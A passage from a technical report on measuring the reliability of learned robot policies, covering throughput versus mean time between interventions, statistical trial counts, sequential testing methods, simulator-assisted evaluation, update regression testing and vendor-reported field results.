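The Productivity-Reliability Plane is a chart with tasks per hour on the horizontal axis and MTBI on the vertical axis. A robot's point on the chart moves up and to the right when the robot improves on both.

In the real-world test, a humanoid packed goods from two bins that held more than a hundred objects in random piles. It picked one item with each hand, waited for an open box to come past on a conveyor, and dropped both items in. Kang and colleagues compared Habilis-β with π0.5 and with GR00T N1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. The last column of the table is calculated from the MTBI.

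| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% | 78 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% | 67 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% | 46 |
| π0.5 | Play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% | 38 |
| Habilis-β | Play and cyclic, sped up | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% | 26 |

Play data are recordings of people steering a robot with no set task. Cyclic data are recordings of a task repeated without a reset in between, so they include the transition from the end of one cycle to the start of the next.

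In the paper's headline comparison, its model completed 124 tasks an hour and π0.5 completed 19. π0.5 reached 79 when given the same kinds of data, so data account for 60 of the 105 extra tasks. The other 45 reflect several changes at once, including a different model and faster movements. The developer tested its own model, and the counts are consistent with a single hour of testing for each policy.

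Even the best result, an MTBI of 137.4 seconds, means about 26 interventions an hour, so the robot is far from working unattended. Staff also reshuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled a bin that was less than a tenth full if the robot had just failed three times. A warehouse that lets its bins run low would probably see worse figures.

Every failed cycle counts as an intervention, so the success rate adds no independent information here. Habilis-β succeeded in 124 cycles and failed in 26, a success rate of 82.7%.

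MTBI also has a weakness, because it can depend on the test's time limits. In the simulated tests, a cycle timed out after 15 seconds on two tasks and after 30 seconds on a third, so a robot that never moved would have had an average MTBI of 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5 with ordinary data succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds. A tester could double such a figure by doubling the time limits. MTBI is therefore only comparable between tests with the same limits, and it means little unless throughput is reported too.

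### What a failure costs

Neither measure includes how long each intervention takes, which often decides which robot is better. Suppose robot A needs 20 seconds per cycle and fails 5% of the time, while robot B needs 25 seconds and fails 1% of the time. Each failure stops work for 120 seconds while someone clears it. If c is the cycle time, f the failure rate and D the length of a stoppage, an average attempt takes c + f·D seconds, so

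good tasks per hour = 3600 · (1 − f) / (c + f · D)

Robot A delivers 131.5 good tasks an hour with 6.9 interventions, and Robot B delivers 136.0 with 1.4. B works more slowly and delivers more only because stoppages are long. Their output is equal when each stoppage lasts 99 seconds. If someone stands next to the robot and clears each failure in 30 seconds, A delivers 159 tasks an hour and B delivers 141. If a technician takes ten minutes to arrive, A drops to 68 and B to 115.

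B's throughput is only 3% higher than A's, but its advantage grows when one operator looks after several robots. Each A's failures take up 14 minutes of the operator's time per hour and each B's less than 3, so one operator could in principle serve four As or 21 Bs. In practice, robots fail at random times, so some would have to wait for help. Suppose the operator takes on three As or fifteen Bs, since either group needs about 41 minutes of help an hour. In a standard queueing model, with random failures and repairs that vary around an average of 120 seconds, waiting reduces output to 117 tasks an hour for each A and 128 for each B. Three As then complete about 350 tasks an hour and fifteen Bs about 1,930. Because robots that share a policy tend to fail together, the real queue could be much longer.

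A robot can also ask for help before it fails. Suppose robot A pauses on 8% of its cycles for a remote operator's answer, which takes 20 seconds, and this prevents four out of five failures. It then successfully completes 156 tasks an hour and uses 7 minutes of human time instead of 14. But it needs help 14 times an hour instead of 7, so its MTBI roughly halves, from 520 to 253 seconds. A developer who optimises for MTBI alone would remove the questions and make the robot worse. Minutes of human time per hour would be a better target, though the benefit depends on the robot recognising when it should ask.

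### The settings that shift the balance

Speed is the most obvious setting to adjust. Kang and colleagues made Habilis-β faster by editing its training demonstrations. AI models separated free movement from contact with objects in each recording, and software thinned out the free movement so that the policy would learn to cross empty space quickly. In simulation, averaged over three tasks, throughput rose from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour and success rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, but mean time between interventions (MTBI) fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds.

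At those success rates, the robot completed about 3.3 tasks per intervention before the change and 3.7 afterwards, so it failed slightly less often per task. Tasks per intervention is the fairer way to compare robots of different speeds. But because the robot attempted many more tasks, its failures came closer together, and the person clearing them would get roughly 92 calls an hour instead of 50. That rate is also higher than the 72 for π0.5 trained on play and cyclic data, although the paper's summary compares Habilis-β only with the weaker π0.5.

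Chunk length is a compromise between limiting compounding error and reacting quickly. π0.7, the 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 movements and executes 15 or 25 of them, so an arm that takes 50 commands a second moves for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds without a new observation. Kang and colleagues cut the computation behind each prediction from ten or more steps to two and used the time saved to observe more often, which should help with a moving conveyor. They say that shorter chunks generally worked better once they had sped up the robot, but their published results do not separate the effect of chunk length from the effects of the other changes.

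Many policies also have a setting called guidance strength. The policy makes one prediction with the instruction, v₁, and one without it, v₀, and combines them as

v = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

At a guidance weight of w = 1, the model makes its ordinary prediction, and a larger w exaggerates the instruction's effect on it. Kang and colleagues found that stronger guidance made the robot follow instructions more closely and often move faster, but also more aggressively. The best weight differed between tasks, and on some the robot did best without guidance.

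In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) use guidance to steer the policy toward good work. They label each training run with its duration, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time they specify quality 5, no mistakes and a duration near the fastest 15% of recorded runs, and set w, in the notation above, between 2.3 and 3.2 for these labels. A deployer can therefore request slower or faster work without retraining the policy.

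A robot can also gain consistency by randomly sampling several chunks, instead of executing the first it draws, and choosing the one that a second network, called a critic, rates highest. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in its tests. The method resembles best-of-k success, except that the critic compares the candidates before the robot executes any of them, so the rejected ones cannot break anything. The gain depends on the critic, because a critic that cannot tell a good grasp from a near miss will choose no better than chance.

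A robot's score depends on how success is defined. For some tasks, Ai and colleagues report points for progress instead of success. Taking out the rubbish is worth 12 points, three of them for fitting a new bag, so a robot that does everything except fit the bag scores 75%. They count their box-building task as a success if the robot folds the box correctly "without major damage". A customer who rejects any dented box would count fewer successes. Before comparing two robots, a buyer should score both by the results it would accept.

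### Do better models gain on both axes?

Consistency and capability can improve together. In the Habilis-β results, better data raised both throughput and MTBI for π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, in simulation and on the real robot. Speeding up a robot does bring its failures closer together, but a better policy can start with higher throughput and a higher MTBI.

A specialist trained for one task could still be more consistent at it than a generalist. Zhang, Qi and Zheng conclude that ACT, the specialist in their test, is the most stable policy under familiar conditions, and that π0 adapts better. Their results under familiar conditions support only part of this conclusion.

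| Task | ACT, success | π0, success | ACT, time to succeed | π0, time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a dish | 86% | 87% | 13 s | 15 s |
| Putting a sponge in a pot | 85% | 83% | 16 s | 21 s |
| Unzipping a bag | 22% | 67% | 16 s | 25 s |
| Folding shorts | 0% | 52% | – | 70 s |

ACT matches π0 on the two easy tasks and does much worse on the two hard ones. The differences of one or two points on the easy tasks are well within chance for 50 trials, and the doubts about these percentages are another reason not to read much into small gaps.

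ACT's main advantage is speed. On the sponge task, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones and each failure adds another 120 seconds, ACT would complete 90 tasks an hour successfully and π0 would complete 72. ACT keeps this lead only while the objects stay where they were in the demonstrations. When Zhang, Qi and Zheng moved them, success fell to 32% for ACT and 80% for π0, and the same calculation gives 12 tasks an hour for ACT and 63 for π0. A deployer who can fix the objects' positions, for example with a tray that has a slot for each item, may reasonably choose ACT, the small specialist model. It also trains in a few hours, while π0 takes a day or two.

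Zhang, Qi and Zheng fine-tuned π0 separately for each task, so their comparison tested it as a specialist with broad pre-training, not as a generalist. The two VLAs they fine-tuned on all the tasks together averaged about 13% under familiar conditions. The results are good evidence for broad pre-training, but they don't show that a single policy can do many jobs dependably.

Ai and colleagues compared a single π0.7 model with specialist models that Physical Intelligence had built from an earlier model, including some tuned by reinforcement learning, with a method called RECAP, to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. π0.7 roughly matched the success rates of the reinforcement-learning specialists and had higher throughput on box building and the hardest laundry task. On other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and changing a bin bag, it came close to specialists trained on demonstrations.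 The company was testing its own model against its own earlier ones, and it reported throughput relative to the specialists rather than in tasks per hour.

Physical Intelligence also trained the generalist, π0.7, on recorded runs from the specialists and from other tests. When Ai and colleagues left out all such autonomous runs, π0.7 did worse on all the espresso, box and laundry tasks, most clearly in throughput. It also did worse when they left out the labels for speed, quality and mistakes. So one model can hold several specialists' skills, but here the specialists had to be developed first.

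In a separate experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the human demonstrations. With the labels, more data kept helping even as the average quality dropped, but without them, adding poorer data could make the policy worse. This suggests that one reason a generalist might be inconsistent is that it imitates a mixture of careful and careless demonstrators, with nothing to indicate which to copy.

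Korniak and colleagues ask whether the specialist stage is necessary. Reinforcement learning usually improves a generalist on one task at a time. They trained on many simulated tasks at once and found that performance also rose on tasks outside the training set. The gains were larger when the training tasks were more numerous and varied. Methods that used a critic generalised better than imitating the successful runs. If these results carry over to real robots, developers would not need to perfect every job separately. However, Korniak and colleagues still describe current generalists as often too unreliable for robust deployment without some adaptation.

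### Build for capability first, or for dependability?

The argument for putting capability first is that a robot with few abilities is consistent only until its surroundings change, as happened with ACT when the objects moved. On this view, breadth is part of reliability, because nobody can keep a home or a hospital ward from changing. A broad model also spreads the cost of development. π0.7 folded shirts on a large industrial arm for which the company had collected no laundry data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, trying the same task on that arm for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time by the company's count. A developer that perfects one narrow product would have to collect new demonstrations to move it to a new arm, and a later generalist model might do the whole job better.

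But an impressive range of abilities is worth little to a customer who has to pay someone to stand next to the robot. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. With robot B's 25-second cycles and 120-second stoppages, a robot with a 70% success rate would complete 41 tasks an hour and need 35 minutes of an operator's time in that hour. Even at 90%, it would complete 88 tasks and need 19 minutes.

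Narrow products have other practical advantages. Their developers can test a larger share of the situations the robot will meet, and can use smaller models. Habilis-β runs on the robot, whereas π0.7 runs on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. π0.7 needs four H100s to generate the optional pictures of intermediate goals that help it with unfamiliar tasks. A robot that relies on a remote computer has an additional point of failure. Narrow products in daily use also produce long recordings of real work, including failures, and this kind of data improved π0.7.

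The argument is partly about timing, because a company can train a broad model and sell it for a narrow job. These comparisons don't show that broad pre-training makes a policy less successful at familiar tasks, though it may make the policy slower. It is therefore sensible for most deployers to adapt a broadly trained policy to one task and confine it to a small operating domain, which they can widen as interventions become rarer.

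How soon to widen the range of tasks a robot attempts depends mostly on how much disruption a failure causes. In a research laboratory, where an engineer is watching anyway and a dropped sponge causes a delay of a few seconds, it makes sense to attempt difficult tasks and accept many failures. On a night shift with one technician for fifteen robots, a robot that can do twice as many kinds of job is still a poor choice if it stops five times as often.

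## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

An operator has to count stops to know whether a robot stops once or five times an hour, and small counts can mislead. Suppose an arm puts away twenty mugs in twenty trials. An arm that drops one mug in ten has a 12% chance of doing the same, so the result does not distinguish a very good robot from a mediocre one.

### What twenty trials can show

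A confidence interval is the range of true success rates that the observed count leaves open. After a perfect score, only its lower end needs working out. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in n trials is pⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound is the rate at which a perfect score would occur 2.5% of the time:

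pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

For twenty trials, the bound is 83.2%, so the test does not rule out a failure rate of one mug in six. Ten successes in ten trials give a bound of 69%.

When some trials fail, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With s successes in n trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

bounds = [s + z²/2 ± z·√(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

This approximation gives 83.9% for twenty out of twenty. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it never goes above 100% and does not shrink to a single point after a perfect score. Abuelsamen uses it to calculate how many trials a given precision requires. The table assumes the worst case, a robot that succeeds half the time.

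| Precision of the success rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Within 20 points | 21 |
| Within 15 points | 39 |
| Within 10 points | 93 |
| Within 5 points | 381 |

After 100 trials, an observed rate of 80% has an interval of 71% to 87%. Few published results are that precise. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that included experiments on real robots, 19 never stated the number of trials. Among the 39 papers with a clear count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15.

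### Showing that failures are rare

Knowing a success rate to within ten percentage points may be enough in a laboratory, but a warehouse operator needs to know whether the robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts, or once in a thousand. The usual way to show that the failure rate is this low is an unbroken run of successes.

Let f be the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out. A robot that fails at rate f gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and a worse robot does so less often. If the developer accepts at most a 5% chance that such a robot passes the test,

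(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, a robot needs 299 trials without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Engineers often use the shortcut n ≈ 3/f, where n is the number of trials and f is the failure rate to rule out, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f when f is small. The bound is one-sided because a robot that is more reliable than claimed is not a problem. By the same standard, twenty successes in twenty trials give a lower bound of 86.1% on the success rate.

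Robots that meet the 1% claim often fail this test. One with a 0.5% failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and even one with a 0.1% rate has only a 74% chance. The test can allow one failure if it runs for 473 trials, or two if it runs for 628. The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures beforehand and can't restart the count after each failure, since otherwise almost any robot would eventually complete 299 clean trials.

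The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test contains easy and hard situations in the proportions the robot will meet at work, and that somebody notices every failure. Searching for difficult scenes violates the second assumption, and so does testing on a tidy bench. If a vision-language model checks for failures and misses a third of them, 299 apparently clean trials are evidence of a failure rate below 1.5% rather than below 1%.

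### Hours and miles

For continuous work, the calculation uses time instead of trials. Under the exponential model, the chance of no intervention in a time t is exp(−t/MTBI). This falls to 5% when t is three times the MTBI, so showing an MTBI above 100 hours takes about 300 hours without an intervention. If one intervention occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 hours. Ten robots can share the hours, as long as they do the same work and don't all fail for the same reason.

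Shorter tests leave wide margins of error. In Kang and colleagues' packing test, the MTBI of 137 seconds for Habilis-β is based on 26 interventions, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 95 to 210 seconds. π0.5, trained on play and cyclic data, needed 38 interventions. Two robots with the same true intervention rate would differ by at least that much in about one test in six, so the one-hour test does not establish that Habilis-β had the better MTBI. Its lead in throughput, however, is too large to attribute to chance.

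The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

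The required distance is shorter for more common events, so a record such as Waymo's provides enough data to assess injuries long before it does for deaths. The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, although developers update the software many times while the fleet covers that distance.

### When 300 trials count as fifteen

Robot trials are rarely independent. If an operator positions the camera slightly wrong before running twenty trials, the robot is more likely to fail in all twenty. The operator may also place objects in a favourable spot out of habit. Over a long run, the gripper pads get dirty, the motors warm up and the bin empties.

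Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same run, and m the number of trials per run. For estimating an average, N trials are then worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 300 trials in 15 runs of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 103. In the extreme case, the set-up decides everything, so that a run either succeeds throughout or fails throughout. Three hundred trials without a failure are then just 15 good set-ups, and they show only that fewer than 18% of set-ups are bad, instead of a failure rate below 1%.

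*HolidayFactory 1.0* reaches the same conclusion for robots that work without resets. Each job starts from the state the previous one left, so the analysis should either treat the whole run as one observation or model the dependence between jobs. Standard corrections for dependence can be unreliable when there are few runs. Ten one-hour runs are therefore usually more informative than one ten-hour run, although only the long run shows what happens after the first hour.

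The unit to count as one observation depends on the claim. A company that has tested its robot in three warehouses has only three observations to support a promise that it will work in a new one, however many boxes the robot has packed. Abuelsamen applies this reasoning to unfamiliar objects. After 100 trials, five on each of 20 objects, the success rate across objects in general is still uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to ten points takes about 93 different objects.

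Testers can reduce the part of the dependence that comes from how they run the test. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2024), which Abuelsamen treats as the field's reference protocol, recommends writing down the success criteria beforehand and having someone else score the runs. To match starting positions, the operator overlays a saved picture of the scene on the live camera image. When comparing two policies, the operator isn't told which is which and alternates between them in one session so that drift affects both equally.

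### Comparing two policies

Developers more often want to know whether one policy is better than another, which takes more data than estimating either policy's success rate. Suppose one policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials and another in 14. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 70%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, developers need 93 trials of each policy.

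Testing both policies from the same starting positions reduces this number, because the scenes where both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. Let δ be the difference between the two success rates and d the share of scenes on which the outcomes differ. Abuelsamen gives the number of matched pairs as

pairs = [1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

Detecting a 20-point difference requires 57 pairs if the policies disagree on 30% of scenes, and 96 if they disagree on 50%. Chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, and at that rate a paired test is no better than an unpaired one. Abuelsamen assumes 30% but notes that published work does not report the disagreement rate.

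Abuelsamen uses such calculations to propose 57 matched trials and 100 trials on unfamiliar objects for each policy and task. Comparing two policies on three tasks takes 942 rollouts, or about 16 hours at one minute each, excluding repairs and scoring. Nobody has run this protocol yet, but the amount of testing is feasible. AutoEval, an automated test station, completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three interventions.

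### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead raises the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and looks once. Each extra look is another opportunity for a convincing lead to appear by chance. If the evaluator compares two identical policies, looks five times at regular intervals and stops at the first "significant" difference, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. With twenty looks it is about 25%. Adding ten trials because the first result was nearly significant also raises the rate, because it adds a second look.

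A sequential test allows for the repeated looks from the start. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present one called STEP for trials that either succeed or fail. It works as follows:

1. Before testing, the evaluator sets the acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the largest number of trials per policy that the budget allows.
2. Each policy runs one trial. The evaluator records three numbers: successes of the old policy, successes of the new one, and rounds so far. If the trials are independent, the order of successes adds nothing.
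3. A map computed in advance assigns every possible combination of these numbers to one of three decisions: the new policy is better, the old one is better, or continue.
4. If the budget runs out before the results reach either of the first two regions, the test ends without a verdict.

The computation sets the regions so that, if the new policy is no better, the chance of ever landing in the "new is better" region stays below 5%. This has to hold for every such pair of success rates, because nobody knows the true ones. The computation also has to spread the 5% over the whole test. Using most of it early settles easy comparisons quickly but leaves little for close ones.

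Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, with the largest savings when the policies being compared perform similarly. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated rollouts. STEP's guarantee requires independent starting conditions. Twenty jobs from one continuous run do not meet this requirement, so the evaluator would have to enter one result per run.

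A success-or-failure score also discards information, since a robot that almost finishes scores the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend early stopping to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each round

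X becomes X · (1 + ξ·(new score − old score))

Here ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which is set before each round using the results of earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better, the bets lose or break even on average, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore check X after every round and declare the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the bet is fixed at 0.5 and the new policy leads by 0.9 to 0.5 in every round, X grows by a fifth each round and passes 20 after 17 rounds.

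On data that included more than 4,500 hardware rollouts, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-length tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. Abuelsamen cites one performance gap that took 80 trials to establish from success counts and 18 from graded scores. But graded scores also credit partial progress, so a policy that usually gets nine tenths of the way through a job may have a higher average score than another policy and still finish fewer jobs. A customer who pays for sealed boxes should therefore compare how many boxes each policy seals.

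Ranking several policies creates more chances for error than comparing two. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and if an evaluator divides a 5% error allowance equally among them, each comparison gets about 0.24% and needs far more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a pair's share to the undecided pairs once the results settle it, and chooses the next policy to run according to where another trial is most useful. If A beats B and B beats C, it doesn't need to compare A with C. The whole ranking still has at most a 5% chance of containing any error, and AnyRank needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with such a guarantee.

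### Borrowing trials from a simulator

AnyRank can also use a simulator's predictions, but only to decide how to divide the error allowance at the start. A poor simulator therefore wastes trials but doesn't make the ranking less trustworthy. A bolder approach is to count simulated results towards the estimate.

The evaluator runs the policy in simulation on a great many scenes, then runs a smaller number both in simulation and on the robot. The estimate is

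success rate = simulated rate on all scenes + average of (real − simulated) on the paired scenes

Suppose the policy succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 100 paired scenes, the robot succeeds 80 times and the simulator predicts 65 successes. The simulator is 15 points too low on the paired scenes, so the estimate is 60% plus 15 points, or 75%.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, so a consistently pessimistic simulator can still be useful. It saves hardware trials only if the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies less from scene to scene than the real outcomes do. In the example, the robot's own results have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the simulator is wrong in only 15 scenes, always by predicting a failure that did not happen, the difference has a variance of 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.13, and the evaluator needs about 20% fewer real trials for the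 same precision. If the simulator wrongly predicts 28 failures and 13 successes, the average error is the same but the variance is 0.39. The evaluator should then ignore the simulator, because using it would require more than twice as many real trials.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) measured how many hardware trials can be saved by pairing them with simulated ones. According to Abuelsamen, pairing saved up to a quarter of the hardware trials when real and simulated outcomes were closely correlated, and none when the correlation was near zero. Finding out which case applies also takes many trials, because even after 100 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.70 means the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.79.

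Some simulators are clearly too inaccurate to help. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones. Even if every simulated success matched a real one, the differences between simulated and real outcomes would have 2.6 times the variance of the real outcomes alone. The method also helps least with the most reliable robots. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time, the simulator has to predict the outcome correctly in about 99% of scenes before it reduces the number of real trials needed, so it has to predict which rare scenes cause failures.

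### Testing an update

Strictly speaking, all this evidence applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Retraining can change behaviour in any situation, including those the old version handled perfectly, and a better average can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 1,000 fixed test cases and the new one fails 40. The new version may have fixed 40 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones. Customers whose work resembles those 30 cases will find that the robot no longer does work it used to do. Gao and colleagues warn of a similar effect in robots that learn one task after another, where a final average can hide skills the robot has forgotten.

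Engineers therefore have to compare the two versions case by case, but a changed outcome does not prove that the update caused it, because many policies act partly at random. If every case had a 5% chance of failure, two runs of the same unchanged policy would disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 cases. Engineers can't attribute the 30 apparent regressions to the update until they have run each one several more times with both versions.

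Every new version has to pass a fixed regression set before release. The set contains ordinary jobs, situations that once caused an intervention, and cases that particular customers depend on. Ten runs per case have a 97% chance of exposing a case that now fails 30% of the time, but only a 40% chance of exposing one that fails 5% of the time. The set therefore catches breakages well but can easily miss a gradual decline. Like any fixed list, it also needs fresh cases alongside it.

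Even an update that is not meant to change behaviour needs testing on the robot. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which developers compressed OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In 80 real rollouts per version across eight tasks, the original scored 71.3%, a 4-bit version 71.9% and an 8-bit version 58.1%. The 8-bit version did worse even though it kept more detail than the 4-bit one. OpenVLA's developers attribute the drop to extra computation, which slowed the policy's reactions. If the rollouts are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the 13-point drop runs from a loss of about 28 points to a slight gain, so the results suggest that the 8-bit version is worse but don't prove it.

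Checks that take less work can miss such problems. *The Gate, Not the Cache* studied a shortcut that skips part of the image processing by reusing earlier results. The shortcut cut success on a set of simulated tasks from 100% to 68%, and the study's checks on individual actions did not detect the damage. Gao and colleagues cite another test, which covered six trained models for the same type of robot. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations correlated only weakly with real-world success (0.31), while success in a well-matched simulator correlated strongly with it (0.92).

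No test before release covers everything, so a careful operator updates a few robots first. Suppose the old version has an MTBI of 100 hours and five robots run the new one for 60 hours each. Over these 300 robot-hours, the operator should expect three interventions if the MTBI is unchanged, or six if it has halved. Withdrawing the update at seven or more interventions would reject a harmless update 3% of the time, but would catch one that halves the MTBI only 39% of the time. With 1,000 robot-hours and withdrawal at 16 or more, those figures rise to 5% and 84%. The first stage of a rollout is therefore useful mainly for catching large losses of reliability, and later stages have to catch smaller ones. Some robots at the same sites should keep the old version during the trial, so that the operator doesn't mistake a difficult week for a bad update.

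This all depends on the operator knowing which version produced each run. Gao and colleagues recommend recording the policy version with every episode and the active configuration of every robot. They also distinguish releasing an update from activating it. Before a robot switches to a new policy, it should check that the policy is compatible with its cameras, controller, monitors and safety filters. A rollback likewise has to restore the whole earlier configuration. If the update also changed the command format or a filter's limits, restoring only the old parameters would create a combination that nobody has tested.

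## How reliable are learned robots in paid work?

The company that supplies a robot is usually the one that measures how reliably it works at a customer's site. It knows the robot better than anyone else, but it also chooses which shift to report and what counts as a failure.

### The field record

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that run its π0.6 model on their own robots. Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses, and Weave's fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco. Neither company is neutral, because both sell their robots' work and wrote for their supplier's website.

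Other developers reported on their own policies. Dyna Robotics (2025) used a pair of fixed arms to fold napkins. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of electronics and cars, used a humanoid in its car factory. Robotics and Automation News (2026) and TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) published the company's figures for March and July. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers an American humanoid's eleven months at a BMW plant. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* repeats an estimate that UBTech, a Shenzhen company, gave the Financial Times for its Walker S2 humanoid.

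*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts goods onto crowded fabric shelves in an Amazon warehouse. Amazon is both the developer and the customer, so it bears the cost of the robot's mistakes. Unlike a VLA, the robot chooses from a set of movements that engineers wrote. Learned models estimate the free space in each bin and predict which placements will succeed.

| Job | Amount of work | Reported result | Speed against a person | Human help | Counted by |
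|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: stowing goods on shelves | Over 500,000 items | Packs as densely as people | 224 items an hour against 243 | One person feeds three robots | Amazon |
| Ultra: packing orders | One full shift | 96.4% autonomy | – | Remote team | Ultra |
| Weave: folding laundry | Full loads | Interventions halved | – | Remote specialists | Weave |
| Dyna: folding napkins | 24 hours | 99.4% success | 60% | None during the run | Dyna |
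| Xiaomi: loading nuts, March 2026 | 3 hours | 90.2% success | Met the line's 76-second cycle | Described as autonomous | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi: loading nuts, July 2026 | – | 98% success (people: 99%) | – | – | Xiaomi |
| Figure 02: loading sheet metal at BMW | Over 1,250 hours | Over 90,000 parts | – | Target of none | Figure |
| UBTech: moving parts, stacking boxes | – | – | 30% to 50% | People change its hands | UBTech |

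No independent tester produced any of these numbers, but BMW, the customer for Figure's robot, has also commented on its work. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, and that it was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. By April it was doing the same job during production, still one robot at a time. Torka later wrote for BMW, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, that the project had shown humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely, but gave no success rate.

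### What the percentages count

Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, 3.6% of an eight-hour shift is about 17 minutes of human control. That could be one long stoppage or a hundred ten-second corrections, and the remote team's work would be very different in each case. If Ultra counted orders instead, the robot needed help with about one order in 28.

Neither reading shows the quality of the packed orders. Ultra's remote team steps in when the policy has trouble, so that the orders are packed correctly. The customer therefore sees the combined performance of the policy and the people, which can be excellent even if the policy often needs help.

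Weave's remote specialists intervene when a fold doesn't look presentable, as well as when the robot is stuck. Weave compared two versions of π0.6 and found that including its own data in pre-training halved the interventions per load. That number would also fall if specialists became more tolerant of crooked sleeves. But repeated missed grasps, which depend much less on taste, also fell by 42%, so the improvement is probably real.

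Dyna reported a 99.4% success rate and no interventions in 24 hours, which means that the arms spoiled about five napkins and kept working without help. Under the protocol that Kang and colleagues used for Habilis-β, every failed cycle counts as an intervention, so the same day's work would have had about five.

A robot can also complete nearly every task and still produce a lot of work that falls below the customer's quality standard. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) compared its new model, DYNA-2, with DYNA-1, the model that had folded the napkins. Both completed 99.9% of tasks in real-world evaluations, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often, so DYNA-1's met it at most about 65% of the time. At a customer's site where neither model had trained, 87% of DYNA-2's work met the standard, compared with only 46% of DYNA-1's.

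A success rate also depends on the unit being counted. The Chinese company AgiBot claimed 99.99% success for its G2 robots during a livestream. According to CHIP (2026), the robots performed 64,828 operations in the livestream and helped to make 17,625 tablets. That is nearly four operations per tablet, so the failure rate per tablet could be almost four times the rate per operation. CHIP warns against comparing the 99.99% figure with Xiaomi's 98%, because the tasks and counting methods differ and AgiBot used a fleet.

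### How much work lies behind a percentage

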